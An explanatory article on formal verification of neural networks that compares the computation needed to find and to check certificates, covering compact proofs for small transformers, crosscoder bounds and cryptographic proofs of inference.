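# The cost of finding and the cost of checking certificates of neural network behavior

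## What a certificate is, and why finding one differs from checking it

A certificate of neural network behavior is data that a simple program can use to confirm a claim about a particular network, for example that the network answers correctly on at least 95% of its possible inputs. Researchers in formal verification and AI safety want such certificates because a test covers only the inputs somebody tried, whereas a certificate covers every input in a stated set. Somebody has to find the certificate, and a computer then has to check it. The amount of work these two tasks require can differ by many orders of magnitude.

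Factoring is a simple example of the difference between finding a certificate and checking one. The factors 83 and 97 certify that 8,051 is not prime, and checking them takes one multiplication. Someone given only 8,051 has to search for the factors, and trial division by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) reaches 83 on the 23rd attempt.

The gap of twenty-three to one is small, but it grows fast with the size of the number. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, as a challenge to codebreakers. *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (Boudot et al., 2020) reports that factoring the 240-digit number on that list took 953 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), 794 of them spent on a single stage, collecting numerical relations. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer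 at the company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on the social network X with the words "divides RSA-260". One division confirms it, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* pointed out. The search behind the post used about 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu values at roughly $414,000, according to Root.cz's Slovak-language report *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*.

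Lu used a known algorithm, but he says better engineering reduced the work in the most demanding stage about tenfold compared with the best publicly known practice. Any estimate of the work needed to find a certificate therefore applies to a particular method at a particular time. The work needed to check one has hardly changed and is still a single division.

### Networks, claims and checkers

A neural network is a function that computes an output from an input using many numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are mostly right. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) write the network as M: X → Y, where X is the set of inputs and Y is the set of outputs. Their claims have the form "the expected score of M over X is at least b". If the score is accuracy and every input is equally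 likely, this means M is right on at least a fraction b of the inputs. The number b is called the bound, and it is tight if it is close to the true accuracy.

Much of the verification literature uses a yes-or-no claim instead. The claim is that for every input x that satisfies a condition P, the network's output satisfies a condition Q (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). The oldest benchmark in the field tests a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property to check is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft it is advising.

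Certificates for computations predate their use with neural networks. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) describes algorithms that take an input x and return an output y together with a witness w, also called a certificate. A separate program, the checker, reads all three and accepts or rejects. Someone must prove once that if x is a legitimate input and w passes the checker's test, then y is correct.

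Computing a greatest common divisor is a small example. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 21 and 15 is 3, and supplies the numbers −2 and 3 as its certificate. The checker confirms that 3 divides both 21 and 15, and that −2 × 21 + 3 × 15 = 3. Any number that divides both 21 and 15 also divides that sum, so no common divisor exceeds 3. Finding this certificate takes almost no extra computation, because a version of Euclid's algorithm produces the two multipliers along with the answer.

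For a neural network, x is the network with its parameters, y is the claim, and w is the certificate. The checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, whatever certificate it receives, including one from a careless or dishonest author. A sound checker may still reject a true claim because the certificate is bad or the checker's method is too crude, so a rejection is weak evidence about the network.

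Gross and colleagues build soundness into their proofs slightly differently. Each proof has a computation C, which takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument Q, which proves that for every network of the given design this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. Running C on a trained network then gives a lower bound on its accuracy. The researchers use what they have learned about how the network works to design C, so a large part of finding the proof happens before C runs.

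A checker can be sound without being useful. If C returns 0 for every network, its bound always holds because accuracy can't be below 0%, and computing it takes almost no work. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a scale from short proofs with loose bounds to long proofs with tight ones, with this trivial proof at one end and brute force at the other.

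### Brute force

Brute force means running the network on every input in the set and recording the results. The certificate is empty, so finding it takes no computation, and checking takes one run of the network per input. The resulting bound equals the true accuracy.

The trouble is the number of inputs. A language network reads tokens, which are words, fragments of words or other symbols from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has v tokens, there are vᵏ inputs of length k, and each additional token multiplies that count by v. The small networks in the experiments of Gross and colleagues, which pick the largest of a few integers, have v = 64 and k = 4, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. A fifth token would raise the count to 1,073,741,824. The researchers stopped at four tokens because brute force was not feasible for longer inputs.

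They estimate that the whole brute-force proof takes on the order of vᵏ⁺¹·k·d operations, where d is the width of the network (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside it). There are vᵏ inputs, and each takes roughly v·k·d operations. Going from four tokens to five therefore multiplies the total by 80, because there are 64 times as many inputs and each takes 5/4 as many operations. With a vocabulary of 50,000, closer to what a real language model uses, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of only ten tokens.

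Networks that read measurements also have too many possible inputs to enumerate. The collision-avoidance network takes five numbers as input. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, there are 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, again more than 10⁴⁷. The usual mathematical treatment takes the inputs to be real numbers, which nobody can enumerate.

The common substitute is sampling, which means running the network on randomly chosen inputs and estimating its accuracy from the results. Sampling takes little compute and is often enough, but it gives a statistical estimate, not a proof. If exactly one of the 16,777,216 inputs above makes a network fail, a random sample of 10,000 will miss it more than 99.9% of the time.

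### Showing a failure and showing there is none

The certificate for the claim that some input makes a network fail is the input itself. Finding that input may take a long search, but checking it only requires running the network on it once.

The claim "No input makes this network fail" has no obvious certificate, because success on a million inputs doesn't rule out failure on the others. Arithmetic has the same asymmetry. A pair of factors greater than 1 proves that a number is composite, but 8,053 is prime and has no such pair. The obvious evidence that it is prime is a record of 24 failed divisions, one for each prime up to 89, and a checker has to repeat the divisions to be sure the record is right. Shorter certificates of primality exist, but they rely on theorems that somebody first had to discover. Complexity theorists use the name NP for the class of problems where a "yes" has a short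 certificate, and coNP for the class where a "no" has one.

The size of a proof that no example exists depends on the method that produces it. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) includes a proof that no two 16-bit numbers multiply to 2³¹ − 1, which is prime. A solver, a program that searches systematically for either an example or a proof that none exists, produced a proof of 2.8 megabytes. A second program expanded it to 11.8 megabytes, in a form that is easier to check, and a third checked it in seconds. A few thousand trial divisions would settle the same question, but the solver treated the multiplication as a circuit of individual bits, and a proof at that level cannot use elementary facts about factors.

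Structure can make the evidence much shorter. ARC gives the example of a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs TRUE. Checking this by brute force would take 2⁸ = 256 cases. But the circuit has two halves that feed a final OR gate, and the lower half is the exact negation of the upper half, gate by gate, so one of them is always true. A checker can confirm this from 23 small facts: one about the final gate, 15 about where the NOT gates sit, and 7 about matching AND gates with OR gates. Someone new to the circuit has to notice the pattern before they can write this certificate. The circuit's designer already knew it, because he had built the lower half by negating the upper one. Most people who want to certify a trained network have to find the pattern themselves, since training produces parameters but no explanation of why they work.

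Sometimes one problem calls for both kinds of evidence. A sorting network is a fixed list of compare-and-swap steps that puts any n numbers in order, and mathematicians want to know the fewest steps that suffice. Harder (2020) notes in *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* that exhibiting one sorting network of a given size certifies that this size is enough. To certify that nothing smaller works, he had to design a special proof system and have his search program write out a derivation in it. He built the derivation from the final state of the search. Producing the certificate this way took significant extra processing, but made it much smaller and faster to verify.

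Accuracy claims fall between the two. A single failing input refutes a claim of perfect accuracy, but refuting "at least 95% accurate" on the 16,777,216 inputs above by showing failures requires 838,861 of them.

### Why nobody has to trust the finder

If the checker is sound, where a certificate came from doesn't affect whether to believe the claim. The worst a wrong certificate can do is make the checker reject. Alkassar and colleagues write that how the output and its witness came about "is of no concern to the user". The finder can be a mathematician, a solver, a training run or an AI system that nobody trusts.

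Only the checker has to be trusted, so the finder can be arbitrarily complicated. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) presents a tool that rewrites programs in Scratch, a visual programming language, to make them more efficient. Its optimizer and test machinery total 5,352 lines of code, but a bug in them cannot cause a bad rewrite to be accepted, because the checker rederives every fact it relies on and rejects any rewrite it cannot verify. The trusted code is not always short, and in this case the checker is the larger program, at 9,921 lines.

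Trust in the result then depends entirely on the checker, and people do make mistakes in checkers. LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, includes a program that finds a largest matching in a graph, meaning a largest set of edges in which no two share an endpoint. The algorithm and its code take 15 pages to describe, while the checker fits on one. LEDA's developers had long assumed that programs so simple must be correct. When Alkassar and colleagues tried to prove the checker correct, they found that it never tested whether the edges in the proposed matching belonged to the graph.

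The work on 2³¹ − 1 contained an even smaller error. The code that read the proof checker's verdict searched for the word "VERIFIED", which also occurs in "NOT VERIFIED". Valid certificates could not expose the error because they do verify. The developers found it when they deliberately submitted an invalid proof and the system accepted it.

Neural networks add the difficulty that a checker can be sound for the version of the network it reads, yet its result may not hold for the network people run. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verification tools often treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while the network in use rounds its numbers at every step, and that the tools usually read a copy of the network translated into a standard file format.

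Simplicity is therefore a design goal for the checker, and so is speed. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) cites an influential recommendation by McConnell and colleagues that a checker's running time should preferably grow only in proportion to the size of what it reads. For a network, this makes a model-sized certificate, with about as many numbers as the network has parameters, especially attractive. The checker has to read the network anyway, so a certificate of that size roughly doubles the reading, and a check whose running time is proportional to that size could take about as much computation as a few runs of the network.

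If a network has n parameters and a certificate of the same size consists of n 16-bit numbers, there are 2¹⁶ⁿ possible certificates. Trying them one by one would take far more computation than running the network on every input. Any workable method must therefore rely on insight or a guided search, and the computation it uses includes the failed attempts. Let F be the computation needed to find a certificate, K the computation needed to check it, N the number of inputs, and r the computation needed to run the network once. A certificate used once, for one network, saves computation over brute force only if F + K is less than N × r. A certificate the size of the network may keep K close to r, but whether it saves computation overall also depends on F.

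## What checking costs: the measured proofs for small transformers

Gross and colleagues measured the checking computation K for 102 ways of proving a lower bound on accuracy. They tried each one on 151 small networks trained to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models, with only one layer. Their training differed only in the random seed, and on average they are right on 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible inputs.

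A network of this kind scores each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. Its attention part sets how much weight each of the four input numbers gets. Its copying part determines what each number adds to the scores, given its weight. A direct path that skips attention also adds to the scores, based only on the last number.

The researchers analyzed one network and found that it uses a simple method. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and the copying part raises the score of whichever number has the weight. On the input 17, 42, 5, 30, the 42 gets nearly three million times the weight of the 30, so the network answers 42. The input 42, 41, 41, 41 is harder because the three 41s together get almost as much weight as the 42. Measurements on the other 150 networks showed the same pattern.

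### What counts as the length of a proof

In each proof, the argument Q justifies the bound that the computation C returns. For brute force, Q is one line, since C computes the accuracy itself. For the cleverer strategies, Q is several pages of lemmas about weighted averages. Either way, people write Q once for all 151 networks, but C has to run again for each one.

A complete written proof would consist of Q followed by a record of every arithmetic step in C's run. That record is much longer than Q, so the researchers take the number of operations in C as the length of the proof. They assume a proof system in which checking time is proportional to length, so the same number also measures checking time. They published only the arguments Q, which they wrote by hand and not in a proof assistant. The bounds treat the network's arithmetic as exact, and the researchers leave the effect of rounding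 to future work.

The researchers counted operations by running their code on dummy arrays that store only their shapes. Some strategies use a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns ordered by size. For these strategies, C includes the operations needed to check that the decomposition is correct, but not those needed to find it. C also excludes the human effort of working out how the network operates.

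### From sixteen million inputs to six thousand cases

The researchers put the cost of brute force, which uses no knowledge of the network, at 2⁴⁷ FLOP, or about 140 trillion operations.

Of the strategies that keep a high bound, the cubic proof takes the least computation, an amount that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It uses the division into attention, copying and direct path, and it relies on a fact about averages. The earlier input 17, 42, 5, 30 can be changed in two ways, by replacing the 5 with a second 17 or the 17 with a second 5. Leaving aside the direct path, which is the same for all three inputs, the researchers prove that for any wrong answer, its score minus the score of 42 on the original input lies between the values of that difference on the two altered inputs. If the network is safely right on both altered inputs, it is also right on the original, so C doesn't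 have to test it.

C therefore tests only inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other, which may appear more than once. It also assumes the worst order for the first three positions instead of trying every order. According to the paper's pseudocode, this leaves 178,816 cases. Each case takes little work, because C multiplies the network's matrices together once at the start and then looks up the results. The total is 2²⁵ FLOP (34 million), or about 190 operations per case.

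C then converts the cases it has tested into a count of inputs. Suppose the largest number is 42, the last is 30, and exactly one of the first three numbers is 42. The other two can each be anything from 0 to 41, which gives 3 × 42² = 5,292 inputs. If 40 of the 42 possible values pass the test, C counts 3 × 40² = 4,800 inputs as correct and leaves out the other 492, though the network may be right on many of them. On average, the cubic proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy.

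The lemmas have to account for how much attention each number actually gets. A cruder argument could rely only on the fact that a weighted average is never worse than its worst term, but it would guarantee nothing. The worst term here is a wrong number with all the attention on it, and a network that ignored the largest number would fail.

The sub-cubic proofs also use the finding that attention rises with the size of a number and hardly depends on which number comes last. C takes a gap g and treats all numbers at least g below the largest as one group. It tests an imaginary worst case that combines the most harmful contribution any number in the group could make with the least favorable attention, even if no single number has both. There are at most 6,301 combinations of largest number, last number and count of smaller numbers. If an input contains a number inside the gap, such as 41 when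 the largest is 42 and g is 2, C counts the input as wrong without testing it.

Someone has to choose a gap for each combination and supply the gaps to C. The theorem holds for every choice, so a bad choice loosens the bound but can't make it false. The table of gaps is therefore a small certificate in the strict sense.

Minimizing over parts of the network separately weakens the accuracy bound. Suppose one quantity is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, and another is −10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2. Their sum is always 0, but their separate minimums add to −10 because they occur at different values of y. One of the researchers' tricks recovers much of the loss by moving the average part of one quantity into the other before minimizing. This raises the average sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2%, while the computation stays at about 2²¹ FLOP (2 million).

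### Comparing proofs at the same bound

A full brute-force run gives a better bound than the cubic proof, so comparing the computation they require would be misleading. But brute force can stop early. Running the network on part of the input set and counting the untested inputs as wrong still gives a valid lower bound, which rises linearly with the amount of computation. To guarantee 95.3%, brute force must test slightly more than 95.3% of the inputs, since the networks make a few mistakes. By the reported figures, this takes about four million times as much computation as the cubic proof.

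The brute-force figure looks high. Dividing 2⁴⁷ by the number of inputs gives 8.4 million operations per input, but multiplying four tokens through each of the network's matrices once takes roughly 70,000. An efficient brute-force program would reduce the cubic proof's advantage to a factor of about 33,000.

| Strategy | Cases tested | FLOP | Average bound | Saving at the same bound, reported count | Saving at 70,000 operations per input |
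|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 16,777,216 | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | none | none |
| Cubic | 178,816 | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 4 million times | 33,000 times |
| Sub-cubic | at most 6,301 | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 47 million times | 390,000 times |

The cubic proof saves computation either way. In the 34 million operations it takes, even the efficient program would check only about 480 inputs, or 0.003% of the total.

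The saving also grows quickly with the length of the input. Gross and colleagues reused their strategies on another 604 networks, some of which pick the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, they estimate that brute force would take 2¹⁴⁸ FLOP, about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof takes 2²⁹ FLOP, only 16 times as much as for four numbers, and finishes in under two minutes, though its average bound falls to 88.4%.

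### Operations per parameter

These proofs take far less computation than brute force, but far more than the ideal, which is a check that takes about as long as reading the network. The network has 8,320 parameters: 2,048 that turn the 64 numbers into vectors of length 32, 128 that mark the four positions, 4,096 in the attention layer's four matrices, and 2,048 that turn the result into scores. The cubic proof takes about 4,000 operations per parameter and the sub-cubic proof about 250, compared with about 8 for running the network once.

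A certificate can be smaller than the network and still take hundreds of times longer to check than the network takes to run, so its size doesn't explain the checking time. The cubic C needs no data beyond the weights, and the sub-cubic C needs at most 6,301 gaps, fewer than the network has parameters.

Much of the computation comes from the copying part. C multiplies several matrices to get a 64-by-64 table of how much each of the 64 numbers adds to each of the 64 scores. This takes on the order of v²·d operations, where v is the vocabulary size and d is the width. The matrices that hold the vocabulary have only about v·d parameters each, so the number of operations per parameter grows with the vocabulary. In a one-layer network with a vocabulary of 50,000, this multiplication alone would take tens of thousands of operations per parameter.

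The researchers found ways to check the attention part and the direct path in about v·d operations, which is close to linear, but they could not do the same for the copying part. The strategies that use these faster checks also give a weaker guarantee, only about 28% to 32% accuracy.

### Why short proofs lose their bounds

The attention part looks easy to handle with a short proof. Multiplied out, it is a 64-by-64 table of how strongly the model attends to each number, for each possible last number. A single pattern, more attention to larger numbers whatever the last number is, accounts for almost all of the table. This pattern's singular value is about 7,800 and the next largest is about 13, so a list of 64 numbers nearly describes the whole table.

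C can only avoid the multiplication, though, if it never computes the table. It has to simplify each matrix in the product and then bound the error this introduces. Each error is small, but C doesn't compute how the errors interact, so a sound bound must allow for the case where they reinforce each other as much as possible. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial. They call this the problem of compounding structureless errors.

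A calculation with random numbers illustrates the size of the effect. The sum of 32 terms, each +1 or −1 at random, typically has a magnitude of about √32, or 5.7. The worst case is 32, which is 5.7 times larger. Multiplying four matrices of width 32 involves three rounds of such sums, so if the entries are random signs, the worst case for an entry of the product is about 180 times its typical size. Each further multiplication increases this ratio by another factor of 5.7. Large language models involve many more multiplications than the networks in this experiment, because they have dozens of layers instead of one.

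The guarantee depends heavily on how C limits the leftover error. One strategy simplifies both the attention part and the direct path. When it limits the error using singular values alone, it guarantees only 0.0003% of the 16,777,216 inputs, or about 57. An efficient program could run the network on those 57 inputs with about the same amount of computation. A better method uses the fact that adding the same amount to every score leaves the answer unchanged, so only differences within a row of the table can change it. With this method, the same simplification guarantees 61.0%.

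Proofs of the same length also tend to give tighter bounds when the single pattern describes a network's attention more completely. For the strategies that rely on singular values, how completely it does so accounts for about 41% of the variation in the bound.

Better mathematics may therefore recover some of the loss, but it can't help where the errors have no structure. The researchers speculate that in many networks there is no short, humanly understandable reason why small errors fail to build up. The errors may just happen to cancel, and the only way to prove it would be to multiply everything out. The researchers suggest that one option is to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

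### Group operations and modular addition

Later work has used the method mainly to grade explanations of networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a general test for explanations obtained by other means, in which a tight bound shows that an explanation is accurate and a short proof shows that it is simple. The paper cites a 2025 paper by Jaburi and colleagues as another example. To grade explanations, researchers want to know a network's true accuracy as well as the bound, which helps explain why the experiments use networks small enough for brute force.

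In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. Each network takes two of the 120 possible rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. It should output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as performing both in turn.

Their checker reads the network together with a string that labels each hidden neuron with its supposed role. From the labels it builds an idealized network in which every neuron plays its role perfectly. Because this network is so symmetrical, the right answer beats the best wrong answer by the same margin on every input, and one run finds that margin. The checker then bounds how far the real network's scores can stray from the idealized ones on each input. It counts the inputs where this bound is smaller than the margin, which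 gives a lower bound on how many inputs the real network gets right. The string is a certificate, and wrong labels can only produce a poor idealized network and a low count.

The check took 0.75 seconds on average and brute force took 2.20 seconds, matching the reported speed-up of about three times. In theory, the running time of brute force grows with the cube of the number of rearrangements and that of the check with the square, which might suggest a speed-up closer to 120 times. At this size, constant factors and overheads evidently offset most of the gain.

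The check guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. Most of the others got a bound of 0%, and the average bound over all 100 was 50.4%. Brute force would cover about 34% of the inputs in the 0.75 seconds the check takes, so on average the check does better than stopping brute force early. This advantage mostly disappears for someone who needs a bound of at least 95% on every network. Running the check first and then using brute force on the 55 networks where it fails would take an average of 1.96 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force alone.

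Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that many did not work the way the explanation described. A checker built on an older explanation of the same task guaranteed 0% for every network. The researchers warn against reading too much into that result, because an explanation can be partly right and still yield a guarantee of 0% if its translation into a proof is too pessimistic.

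*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a linear-time check. The networks it studies add two numbers from 0 to 58 and output the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Unlike the networks that pick the largest number, these contain a layer of 512 neurons that each pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. Earlier researchers had described what this layer does only by running all 3,481 inputs through it.

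Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. Each neuron acts as one thin rectangle under a curve, whose width and height come from the weights. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, the exact area under the curve is proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), where k is one of a few frequencies the network has learned. The area is largest when c is the correct answer. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits the error from a rectangle of a given width. Adding up these limits takes one pass over the neurons, and the same total holds for every a, b and c.

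In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, this method proves that the error is at most 48% to 70% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency. The actual error, which they computed by brute force, is between 3% and 5%. The bound is good enough to show that the explanation captures something real, but it covers only one layer's error, not the accuracy of the whole network. The bound is loose because the rectangles cover too much area in some places and too little in others. These errors partly cancel, but the researchers know of no efficient way to compute how much.

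## What the total cost includes and what it should be compared with

In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (March 2025), Gross, who led the work on networks that pick the largest number, told Daniel Filan that he defines compact proofs as "proofs that are quick to check, not proofs that are easy to find". He and his colleagues normally don't count the time they spend studying a network. They also don't count how hard it was to find a complicated string that a proof contains.

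This makes sense for his main purpose, grading explanations. Taking a year to find a good explanation of a network doesn't make the explanation any worse. But someone who wants a guarantee about the network has to spend that year too.

Gross told Filan that he first sets a budget, for example an amount of computation that grows at most with the cube of the vocabulary size. He then goes through the network part by part and works out how much of its behavior he can capture within that budget. Many attempts fail. Some of the 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues tried guarantee almost nothing, and the finding cost also includes the work on those. The researchers also ran brute force on all 151 networks to compare their bounds with the true accuracies, so the experiment as a whole saved no computation, though its results may save some later.

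### When a certificate repays its finding cost

Write B for N × r, the cost of brute force on one network. If researchers pay the finding cost F once and the checking cost K for each of n networks of the same kind, the certificates save something if

F + nK < nB, or equivalently n > F / (B − K).

If K is greater than B, the total cost exceeds that of brute force for any number of networks. If K is much smaller than B, the total is lower roughly whenever F is less than the cost of brute force on all n networks.

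Gross told Filan that brute force takes about 60 to 90 seconds on one network that picks the largest of four numbers. Each additional number multiplies the count of possible inputs by 64. The table applies that growth to his figure and assumes that finding the proof took one month, or 30 days of machine time. It leaves out K, which matters only in the first row because the cubic proof finishes in under two minutes even for 20 numbers.

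| Numbers in the input | Brute force, one network | Brute force, 151 networks | Networks needed to repay a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 to 1.5 minutes | 2.5 to 3.8 hours | about 29,000 to 43,000 |
| 5 | 64 to 96 minutes | 7 to 10 days | 450 to 675 |
| 6 | 3 to 4 days | 14 to 21 months | 8 to 11 |
| 7 | 6 to 9 months | 75 to 113 years | 1 |

A month of research is worthwhile for a single network with inputs of seven or more numbers, or for 151 networks with inputs of six or more. The times in the table are too low because longer inputs also take more operations to process, but correcting for this would add at most 75% to any row.

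A month of a researcher's time costs more than a month of machine time. If a researcher costs $15,000 a month and a machine costs $2 an hour, a month of research costs as much as 7,500 machine hours, or about ten months of machine time. At these prices, the break-even point rises from seven numbers to eight for one network and stays at six for 151 networks. Each number multiplies B by 64, so even a tenfold error in F moves the break-even point by at most one number.

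The same growth soon makes brute force infeasible. By the researchers' count, brute force takes 2⁴⁷ FLOP for four numbers, which grows to about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for ten. That is close to the research organization Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. For 20 numbers, the researchers estimate 2¹⁴⁸ FLOP, nearly 2 × 10¹⁹ times Epoch's figure for GPT-4. Gross told Filan that 20 numbers would take something like GPT-4's training time, which would be about right for a vocabulary of eight or nine rather than the 64 used here.

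### Costs that come back with every network

Part of the finding cost, f, recurs each time someone certifies another network. The condition then becomes F + n(f + K) < nB, so reuse can help only if f + K is less than B.

The sub-cubic proof for the largest of four numbers has such a cost because somebody has to choose the gaps it uses to group small numbers together. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), slides from a talk on this work, describes the researchers' search for these gaps as slow. A simple search would run the whole check once for each of the 63 possible gaps and keep the best gap for each combination. At about 2 million operations per run, that is roughly 130 million operations. The cubic proof needs no search, takes 34 million operations and guarantees 95.3%, compared with 70.2% for the sub-cubic proof. With such a search, the sub-cubic proof would take about four times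 as many operations in total as the cubic proof, even though it is quicker to check.

Some work can also be reused across tasks. Filan supervised part of the work on group operations and had the impression that much of it was tedious calculation with error terms. Gross replied that the idealized network differs from task to task, but the calculations that bound the real network's distance from it don't have to. He says the calculations he developed for picking the largest number turned out to be exactly the same for group operations and modular addition. If he is right, part of the work counted in F is already done when researchers start on a new task.

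Several people may also want to check the same certificate. If m people each need to be sure about each of n networks, and none of them trusts the others, they would have to run brute force m times per network without certificates. Certificates then cost less than brute force if F + n(f + mK) < nmB. A high per-network cost f can be worthwhile in this case, as long as K is small and m is large.

### A certificate that contains the dataset

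According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), on which Gross is a corresponding author, the main obstacle to using compact proofs more widely is that each network and task needs a proof written by hand. The paper proposes replacing most of this manual work with computation. Researchers would prove once that a procedure gives valid bounds, and then apply it to any network for which they have trained a crosscoder.

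A crosscoder is a second, simpler network that learns to summarize the first one's internal activity. Anthropic's interpretability researchers proposed it in their Transformer Circuits Thread, reasoning that layers should be analyzed together because several of them can represent a feature jointly. In the 2026 experiments, the first network is TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories. The crosscoder reads its activity at 17 points, with 768 numbers at each, or 13,056 numbers for every token. It converts these into the strengths of 1,536 features, only about 20 of which are active on a typical token. It then uses those strengths to approximate all 13,056 original numbers.

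The claim to be certified is about the network's average loss on a dataset, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. The certificate consists of the crosscoder and the encoded dataset. The crosscoder has about 40 million parameters, so it is comparable in size to the network. The encoded dataset lists the active features and their strengths for every token in the dataset's 2.1 million stories. If an average story has 200 tokens and each active feature takes 27 bits to record, the encoded dataset takes up about 28 gigabytes, hundreds of times more than the network.

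Gross described the check to Filan in three steps. The checker decodes each token's features straight to the last layer and computes the loss the network would have if the crosscoder were perfect. It then decodes the same features to the first layer and measures how far the result is from the real input. Finally, it bounds how much that difference could grow through the network. Doing this for every token would save no computation, so the checker runs each feature through the network separately and tests every pair of features for interactions. As with the table of gaps, a wrongly encoded dataset can only loosen the bound.

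Let T be the number of tokens in the dataset, p the number of operations needed to run the network on one token, g the number of features, d the width of the network, and v the size of its vocabulary. Brute force takes about T × p operations. Gross estimated that the check takes about T × d × v operations for the decoding, plus g² × p for the pairs of features. He and Filan tried during the interview to work out which was larger but didn't settle it. Gross conceded that the crosscoder might save no computation over brute force.

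For TinyStories-Instruct-33M, the checker saves less than half of the computation brute force needs, because it skips the network's layers but still has to compute the scores from the last layer's output. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, that step takes roughly 38 million multiplications per token, while the four layers together take about 28 million. The number of pairs is not what limits the saving, since there are about 2.4 million pairs, compared with some 420 million tokens.

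Finding the certificate takes more compute than checking it saves. Encoding the dataset requires running the network on every token and recording its activity, which already takes as much compute as brute force. Gross calls this step extremely expensive and suggests that sampling could reduce the compute, though the result would then be probabilistic. Without sampling, encoding and checking together take more than one and a half times as much compute as brute force, not counting the crosscoder's training. Each training run took less than three hours on one GPU, and the researchers made several runs with different settings.

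Checking looks more efficient for a larger network. The seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, uses only about 2% of its computation on the last step. It was trained on about two trillion tokens, so the test of pairs would take less computation than brute force if the crosscoder had fewer than 1.4 million features. Encoding the data would still require running the network on every token, so a certificate of this kind could be worthwhile only if many people wanted to check it.

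There is also no useful bound for a whole network to check yet. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports useful bounds only for single layers of neurons. One reason is that worst-case errors compound from layer to layer; they also compound in the shortest proofs for small transformers. Another reason is that features interact. At a typical neuron, the strongest feature accounts for only 30% of the total signal. A training penalty raised this share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%, and the whole-network bound was still not useful.

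Gross had expected this. He told Filan that the bounds would almost certainly be worthless unless the number of features came close to the number of data points. With that many features, the number of pairs would be close to the square of the number of data points, and testing them would take far more computation than brute force.

### Proving that somebody ran brute force

Cryptography can provide a small, quickly checked certificate of a network's exact accuracy without anyone understanding the network. One party computes the accuracy by brute force, then produces a cryptographic proof that it ran the computation correctly. Such proof systems are called succinct, which *zkLLMPoT* (2026) defines as having a proof size and verification time that grow more slowly than the computation.

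Their soundness is slightly weaker than an ordinary checker's because false proofs that would pass exist, but a dishonest prover with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted. In return, the proof can hide the network's parameters. The operator publishes a short fingerprint of the parameters, and the proof shows that the network with that fingerprint produced the stated result.

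*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives figures for an existing system, zkLLM, on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 network. Proving a single run took 388.3 seconds, and verifying the 183-kilobyte proof took 2.36 seconds. A modern GPU can run a network of this size on a page of text in well under a second, so proving the run took hundreds of times as long as the run itself. Verifying the proof also took longer than repeating the run, so the proof helps only a checker who lacks the parameters or the hardware.

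At zkLLM's speed, proving one million runs one after another would take about 12 years, and verifying them separately would take 27 days. Cryptographers can combine many proofs into one, which removes most of the verification time, but the prover still has to process every run.

Verification can be much faster than zkLLM's. *NanoZK* (2026) reports a verification time of about 22 milliseconds for a 12-layer transformer, or about 2 milliseconds if the checker verifies the layers in parallel. The lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* verifies in 12.44 milliseconds and also makes proving fast. The operator commits to a record of the whole run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes. A checker who reads only part of the record can also miss an error in the rest.

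Theorists worked out the general idea before anyone applied it to neural networks. They call a proof system doubly efficient if the prover does only polynomially more work than the computation requires and the checker's work is nearly proportional to the length of the input. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum presented such a system for computations with many parallel steps and few successive ones. The prover and the checker exchange messages, and even a prover with unlimited computing power has only a tiny chance of convincing the checker of a false result.

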